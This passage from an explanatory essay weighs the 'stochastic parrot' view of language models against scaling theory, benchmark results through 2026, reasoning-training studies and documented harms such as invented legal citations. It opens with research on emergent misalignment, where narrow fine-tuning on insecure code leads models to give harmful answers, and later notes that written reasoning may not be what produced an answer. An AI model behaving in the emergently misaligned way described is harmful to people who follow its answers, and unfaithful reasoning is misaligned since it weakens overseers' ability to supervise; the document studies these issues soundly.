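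A model that gives an ugly answer about enslaving humans won't necessarily try to enslave anyone. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and they warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. But a harmful answer can still hurt the person who follows it.

If a few bad examples can strengthen a bad character, developers might also be able to use a few good examples to strengthen a good one, even in situations nobody trained for. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* notes that some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, found this encouraging because they had feared that good behaviour would never spread beyond the trained examples. The post also warns that a character is not a very stable safeguard if a little bad code can displace it.

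## Predicted ceilings and measured progress

The last of the four inferences is that language models will stop improving before they reach general intelligence. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this of a system that only retrieves. If a model answers each question by finding the most similar example in its training data and copying the answer, its error depends on how far that example is from the question. More data narrows the gaps between examples, but can do so extremely slowly.

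### The cost of copying the nearest example

A hundred evenly spaced examples on a line one metre long are about a centimetre apart. Spread over a square metre, they form a ten-by-ten grid and are about ten centimetres apart. In d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways in which questions can differ, n examples leave gaps of about n^(−1/d). Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, prove that if the right answer changes smoothly from one question to the next, the error of a well-trained model shrinks at least this fast:

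error ≤ constant × n^(−1/d)

A system that copies generally needs about 2ᵈ times as much data to halve its error, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. In 20 dimensions, that is about a million times as much. A system with a billion examples would need about 10¹⁵ to halve its error and 10²¹ to halve it again.

A model that does more than copy can greatly reduce this requirement. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, picture a model as dividing the space of questions into small regions. If the model gives one fixed answer in each region, halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many regions. If it instead fits a slope within each region, the error falls with the square of the region's width, so about a thousand times as many (2¹⁰) are enough.

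A problem that splits into independent parts needs even fewer regions, because the number depends only on the largest part. A 20-dimensional problem made of four independent 5-dimensional parts needs only 2⁵ = 32 times as many regions, even with fixed answers. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed experimentally that networks can take advantage of such splits.

They also compared their theory with real language models. The theory predicts that prediction error falls with model size N as N^(−α), where α is at least about 4/d. They measured d at 90 or more, so the predicted minimum for α is 0.044 or less, while the observed α was about 0.076. Halving the error would take a model about 6 million times larger at the minimum rate and about 9,000 times larger at the observed rate. Language models therefore improve faster than the theory guarantees, perhaps because language has more structure than an arbitrary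 function, or because the measurement overstated d.

All of this assumes that new questions resemble the training data. For a wholly new kind of task, more ordinary text may provide no closer examples, and in that case a model that only copies would stop improving. This is the version of the argument that matters for general intelligence, and researchers can test it only with unfamiliar tasks.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

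As developers add data and computing power, a model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. A lookup table can also produce such a curve, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model's understanding is growing.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a program that stores every labelled item it sees and fails on every item it hasn't seen. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the program's expected error after n examples is

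Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the chance that item i comes next and was missing from the first n examples. In word frequencies and many other kinds of data, the ith most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)), where α is now a property of the data. Hutter shows that the error then falls roughly as the power law n^(−α/(α+1)), even though the program never generalises.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same curve from a different kind of learner. It assumes that a network learns separate units of knowledge or skill, starting with the most useful. A unit may retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm.

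To show that this can happen, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network received 100 binary digits and had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. Each puzzle has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a table of whole inputs would be useless and the network had to learn which digits mattered. The networks learned individual puzzles quite suddenly, roughly from most to least common, but the average error fell smoothly.

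Their formula for how the error falls with more data has the same exponent as Hutter's, α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, the value in the puzzle experiment, both learners need about 11 times as much data to halve their error, so we can't tell from the curve alone which learner produced it.

Factories also have learning curves of this kind. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), each doubling of an aircraft maker's total output cuts the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. The paper derives power laws from a long tail of rare situations, which any learner has to master one by one.

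### What the sceptics forecast

Specific forecasts are more informative than the curve. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". None of its five completions gave the answer as eight. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", where a pure LM is a model trained only on text.

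This forecast did badly within three years. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with ordinary training on text, and it became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised. The GPT-3 result matters because one could object that GPT-4, which also learned from human feedback, is not a pure language model.

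The same paper makes a more careful forecast of its own. The fine-tuned GPT-3 failed on problems larger than those it was trained on, even when the training included worked solutions. One $50,000 training run continued far past the point where accuracy stopped rising, but this didn't help. The models often got the first and last digits of a product right, because those depend on only a few digits of the inputs. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match pieces of a calculation to pieces from their training data, and thought the underlying weakness "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution".

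One argument for a ceiling is that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls to one half after about 0.69/ε steps, which is about 69 steps when ε is 1% and 690 when ε is 0.1%. The argument explains why any given model fails on long enough problems, but it sets no fixed limit for better models, and a model that can check its work can handle longer problems still.

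In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the broader claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. In his best-known example from that year, someone pushes a table with an object on it. He thought no amount of text would teach a model that the object moves with the table.

Unlike Bender, LeCun does not object to prediction as such. He said on the podcast that intelligence may well be "just statistics" of a particular kind, and that learning to fill in missing information was the best approach available. His complaint is about the data. In remarks quoted by *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about a megabyte per second through the eyes. That comes to

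16,000 × 3,600 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun concludes that we are "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". The calculation doesn't quite support this, because a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, holds about as many bytes as the child has seen. He also needs the premise that sight teaches things that text can't. That may be true, but it is a claim about the content of the data rather than the amount.

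The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" from larger models. He also argued that these systems would stay too unreliable for work in which one error can kill someone, unless engineers combined them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

Marcus's evidence included a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A rule-based program beat the best neural networks by three to one. He reasoned that nobody can memorise such a game, so a player has to understand the things in it and how they relate.

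François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, built a series of tests around a similar idea. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and untrained members of the public could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks as ones that "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans".

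### What the tests measured

The ARC tests come closest to the experiment needed to test the ceiling argument. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize (2026) keeps one set of games hidden, so models can't have memorised those.

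When the test came out in March 2026, the results were what the retrieval view would predict. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but its preview version scored 0.37% on the new games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the paper's April revision, at 0.50%.

The prediction didn't hold for long. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that runs the model and controls what it can remember.

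ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair basis for comparing models, and even that score rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in under six months.

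There is some evidence about what Astra can do on ARC-AGI-2 without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports much better performance on older ARC tests and on other tasks that need several steps in a row, such as following a chain of look-ups. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks in this setting, while GPT-5.5 had reached the top of only four. Dziri and colleagues expected multi-step tasks like these to stay hard, although the post doesn't repeat their multiplication test.

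Progress in mathematics was similarly fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers. When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors across the FrontierMath collection and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but removing seven problems can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

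METR tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on these tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

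In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an estimated time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't measure every release, and no figure for GPT-6 Astra seems to have appeared. If the reported horizons now stop rising, that may only mean that METR lacks tasks long enough to measure further increases.

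METR's January figures imply a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, puts growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. The post still predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The measurements can't yet confirm or refute this prediction.

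### How the forecasts did

| Date | Claim | Test | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: no pure language model can add three and five. | Simple arithmetic | Wrong. By 2023 models could do much harder sums. |
| 2022 | LeCun: text can't teach a model that an object moves with a pushed table. | Asking a model what happens | Wrong as a forecast about answers, though the example is now a poor test. |
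| 2022 | Marcus in Nautilus: larger models may be near diminishing returns. | New or hidden tasks | Wrong about timing. Scores rose steeply for years afterwards. |
| 2022 | Marcus: these systems will remain unreliable. | Error rates in demanding work | Right so far. |
| 2023 | Dziri and colleagues: writing out steps can't fix failures on more complex problems. | Long, unfamiliar multi-step tasks | Mostly wrong as a limit. Errors still accumulate on long tasks. |
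| January 2026 | *ARC Prize 2025*: ARC tasks are hard for AI and easy for people. | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 | No longer true of the first. True of the third in March, much less so by September. |

LeCun's example is now a poor test. Current chatbots answer the question easily, but they could be retrieving the answer from the interview or the many online discussions of it. Many current models also learn from images, so their success wouldn't refute a claim about text alone.

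Marcus's forecast of unreliability has held up better than his remark about diminishing returns. A time horizon at a 50% success rate also measures unreliability, since the model fails half the tasks of that length. OpenAI also had to withdraw or revise some of its 722 mathematical manuscripts. But a forecast of continued errors is modest and doesn't imply that a model's best work will stop improving.

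### What the sceptics can reply

The usual objection to rising scores is contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them got into the training data. Hidden tasks address direct copying, which is why *ARC Prize 2025* reports top scores only on hidden sets. But once a test's format is public, developers can still train on thousands of similar games, and a model may improve at ARC-like games without improving at unfamiliar tasks in general.

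The scores give this objection some support. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which had been public for years, and about 30% on ARC-AGI-3, though people find both easy. Astra's gap was smaller, about 36 points with the Standard harness, if OpenAI's own figure of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is right. If the best models score nearly zero on a fourth ARC test, the sceptics will have a good case that each success was specific to one test.

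Sceptics can also credit the harness instead of the model. Astra gained 37 points from a change of harness alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an even clearer case from July, a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986. Tycho can build a program that simulates a game's rules, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Its builders could practise on those games, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would do on hidden ones.

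Marcus recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols, and a language model that uses a program to simulate a game does this. Some of the recent gains also come from reinforcement learning on reasoning rather than from larger models. Both facts support his claim that scaling alone is not enough, but they offer little reassurance about risk, because agents are given tools.

A similar answer applies to METR's 50% bar. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. With h at 16 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes, and a hospital or a bank might well care more about the 99% figure.

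An attacker may not need high reliability. If attempts take few resources and are independent, and success is easy to recognise, five attempts at a task with a 50% success rate give a 97% chance that at least one works. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that METR's stricter measure, the 80% horizon, has also been rising quickly, doubling about every four months.

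The sceptics' best evidence comes from tests on real research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interprets OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. Two case studies are a small sample, but their results match those in mathematics, where Astra solved nearly all of Epoch AI's problems with known answers but few of its open ones.

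Benchmarks tend to have clear goals and quick ways to check an answer. Research often has neither, so progress on benchmarks probably overstates progress in models' ability to do research. The evidence so far contradicts the strong form of the inference, that scores on new and private tasks will stop rising. It leaves open the weak form, that models will always do much worse on unfamiliar tasks than on equally difficult familiar ones.

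### Where LeCun, Marcus and Chollet stand

None of the three has accepted that language models have reached general intelligence. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun still calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim is about where the method ends up and sets no limit on what models can do before then.

In September, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He has told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. No result so far contradicts that claim, which is narrower than the essay's warning about diminishing returns.

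Chollet's foundation has changed its view more in response to the evidence. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model is a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. Launch posts naturally quote praise, but the foundation's own scores support Kamradt. The foundation says it is not claiming Astra is a general intelligence. A high score on one set of unfamiliar games does not establish how well the model would do on another.

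## Whether reasoning training adds abilities or selects them

Many of the recent gains came from reasoning models, language models that developers train further, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. The parrot view concerns systems that learn to predict text, but this training rewards correct answers. The view still applies if the training only makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. If the training creates new abilities, forecasts based on what text prediction can teach will be too low.

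### Rewarding correct answers

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer without a human judge. One round, in the basic form that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, goes like this:

1. The model receives a question to which the developers know the answer.
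2. It writes several attempts, each with some reasoning and then a final answer in a marked place.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more probable and failed ones less probable.

A common algorithm, GRPO, grades each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

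If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, and in this basic form nobody grades the reasoning either.

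### What the written steps add

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which apply a fixed number of layers of computation for each token. This limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out before it writes a token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more transformers can compute when they write intermediate steps.

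Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't track the ball through swap lists of every length, unless two classes of problem that most experts believe are different turn out to be the same. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each step is easy because the text serves as its memory.

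For an input of length n, the results are:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰, which excludes the cups if the usual conjecture holds |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

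The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. They also assume an idealised form of attention and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found a similar benefit with finite precision. There may be far too many steps to run in practice.

So a fixed number of layers is a good reason to expect a model to fail when it answers at once, but not when it can write as much as it needs. However, a base model can also write out steps, so we can't tell from the theorem what reinforcement learning adds.

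### One attempt or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

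Training can therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 1% to 60%, while its pass@256 falls from 92% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. The table gives their percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems, of which Omni-MATH is the harder.

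| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The trained model did far better than the base model on the first attempt, but slightly worse when each had 256 attempts. The same pattern appeared in other models and in tests on programming and on problems with pictures. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

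The trained model also solved few problems that the base model did not. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one listed group of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME24, they could judge the base model's reasoning for six such problems, and the model had written at least one valid solution for five of them.

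"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model can already produce. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning started from nothing and discovered new strategies, but a language model has far more possible moves. It relies on its earlier training to find anything worth rewarding, which tends to keep it close to what it already does. By contrast, a small model that learned from reasoning written by a stronger one did better than its base model, however many attempts the two were given.

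This is the best evidence for a deflationary reading of reasoning models, but what a model "can already produce" depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could produce anything with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but say they used realistic numbers of attempts.

Picking the one right answer out of 256 also requires a checker. Training makes a model more likely to be right the first time, so it needs the checker less often. That is a large practical gain even if the training added no new solution.

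### How selection could build something new

Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on the separate steps raises each success rate to 90%, the model will complete the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The base model could already do each step occasionally, but the ability to do the whole task is new for practical purposes.

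*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this account with theory and experiments, and describes other studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training. ProRL (2025), a well-known study on this side, attributes such gains to much longer training. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) reports that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

All of this training faces the difficulty that problems the model never solves produce no reward. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will include a success to learn from only about 8% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, they almost never will. A natural solution is a curriculum, which orders the problems so that success on easier ones makes the model more likely to solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity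 in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond its base model's limits.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yue and colleagues studied standard training on ordinary problem sets and left open whether a model given more training or a different setup could overtake the base model. Their results describe that training well but don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. However, more of the same training didn't help in their experiment, where pass@256 kept falling through the last step they tested.

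### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A group at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
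- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

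Many readers took this as proof that the models don't reason. Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped early to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

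Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they pointed out that output limits don't explain most of the failures. Eight disks need only 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the standard solution is widely available online and a model could simply retrieve it.

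Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at about eight disks even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer doesn't fully explain the failures. In River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few valid routes.

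The original paper suggested that models fail at River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web. Approximate retrieval predicts roughly the same thing, but crossings with 100 pairs must be even rarer.

### Collapse without a change of method

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again found sharp drops in accuracy, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. They reason that as problems grow, accuracy should fall gradually if a model is using a real algorithm and abruptly if it is matching patterns.

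That inference is doubtful, because small errors can also produce an abrupt fall. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that slight inaccuracies in a model's attention build up over a long task until one of them changes a token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2 it reduces to

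accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Let c be the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi and r be 0.0001 (both q and r are chosen here for illustration). Accuracy is then 92% with six disks, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. The model works in the same way throughout, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models, with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. Google DeepMind, which employs one of the two researchers, makes two of the models. The formula fitted most of the results very well but failed completely in one case. Because it fits so well elsewhere, a sudden collapse in performance can't show that the models don't reason, though the fit doesn't prove that they do.

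Testers could learn more by checking where the mistakes occur. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write both the next move and the position it leads to. A wrong move points to a different weakness than a correct move followed by the wrong position.

### Is simulated reasoning reasoning?

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie say they think the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but no longer fits. They accept that reasoning models lack common sense and don't understand as people do. But these models write out a line of thought, test it, correct it and use the result, which a parrot can't do with its own phrases. Kempt and Lavie argue that if reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information, then imitating the process well enough is a way of reasoning. People also often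 reason by methods they picked up from others without grasping the principles.

Felin and Holweg argue that people reason from theories about what causes what, while models have only data. Kempt and Lavie reply that this may separate models from the best human reasoners, but that most people rely on experience and rules of thumb most of the time.

Their other complaint is that the metaphor affects how people judge risk, because it turns a claim about what language models are into a claim about what they can't do. Someone who hears that chatbots are parrots may underestimate them, take fewer precautions and see less need for regulation. This is plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment showing that effect.

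A critic can reply that Kempt and Lavie draw the line between parroting and reasoning in the wrong place. They allow that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, might be parrots, yet Yue and colleagues found valid solutions in the output of such models. If writing and using the steps in those solutions counts as reasoning, base models sometimes reason too. If it doesn't, training a model to write the steps more often can't turn them into reasoning.

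The critic can add that the answer may not depend on the written steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about training that rewards only final answers. Kempt and Lavie themselves cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens did as well as written reasoning on some tasks.

This reply seriously weakens the claim that reasoning training marks the boundary, but it doesn't support the parrot view, because it suggests that base models are more capable than the metaphor implies. The models are also harder to supervise, since the steps a person reads may not be what led to the answer.

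### What to expect from more training

If reasoning training only selects among abilities the base model already has, its gains should level off near the score the base model reaches with many attempts. That could still leave room for large gains. In the Omni-MATH results, the trained model scored 28% on its first attempt, while the base model scored 69% with 256 attempts. Progress beyond that level would require a better base model or a stronger model to learn from, and the second option isn't available to the strongest model.

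If reasoning training selects abilities the base model already has, the base model's rare successes would also be a warning sign for evaluators. A base model that finds a working attack on a computer system once in 200 attempts could do so routinely after more training, but an evaluator who gave it five attempts would probably record that it can't find one.

If training can combine skills, even thousands of attempts by the base model might not show what it will be able to do after training. We should then expect the fastest progress on long tasks with parts that software can check, such as programming, and slower progress on tasks that take weeks to check in a laboratory.

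The explanations of the puzzle failures also lead to different forecasts. In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, cutting the noise r to a quarter of its value doubles the length of task a model can complete at the same accuracy, so steady improvement would keep increasing the length at which accuracy collapses. If Utsho and colleagues are right that the models rely on brittle tricks specific to each kind of puzzle, training on one kind should do little to improve performance on another. GPT-6 Astra's scores on hidden games are some evidence against that, although developers may have trained it on similar games.

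## Harms that the views themselves predict

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that popularised comparing language models to parrots, lists dangers that mostly come from fluent text with no intended meaning behind it. These dangers don't require a model to discover anything, pursue a goal or become generally intelligent, so a person who accepts all four inferences should still expect them.

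### What the 2021 paper warned about

The first danger is misplaced trust. Bender and colleagues argue that readers imagine a writer behind a machine's text, and these readers may also assume that someone vouches for it. Fluency also hides mistakes. Bender and colleagues describe a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. If the translation had been clumsily worded, someone might have suspected a mistake.

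Another danger is bias. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can make the bias worse. The developers of one large collection dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, and so probably lost much of what gay and transgender people had written about themselves. A model trained on such text repeats the prejudices in it, people publish the output, and developers train later models on what was published.

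Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can document. That would help, but developers could still miss some of the data that makes a model more discriminatory, because even training on insecure code can have that effect.

The paper also warns that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it, which suits people who don't care whether the text is true. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, and an extremist group could fill a message board with posts from such characters to make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people.

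The final harm is environmental. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They add that running a model may eventually do more environmental harm than training it, and that the people whom climate change hurts most are among the least likely to benefit from language models.

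This last harm doesn't depend on the parrot view, because a machine that understood everything could use just as much electricity. The view affects only whether the output seems worth that electricity. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used 460 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 52 gigawatts on average. That figure covers everything data centres do, so it doesn't measure language models' share.

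### Invented cases in court

Court records document misplaced trust in chatbots unusually well, because anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. Typically, someone asks a chatbot for precedents, gets plausible but invented case names, known as hallucinations, and files them without checking.

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. By October 2026 the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

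These counts are not error rates. The number of decisions depends on three things:

decisions = filings that use AI × share with an uncorrected invention × share that a court notices and writes about

Any of the three could have risen. The count could have grown even as models became more accurate, if many more people used them or judges became more alert. The database also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

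A separate Canadian count shows similar growth. Law360 Canada (2026) reports 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. There were 7 such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the 111. In Britain, the tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

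Checking that a cited case exists will not catch every AI error in a court filing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

Giving the model access to real documents doesn't solve the problem either. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites these figures from a 2025 article, so current tools may do better.

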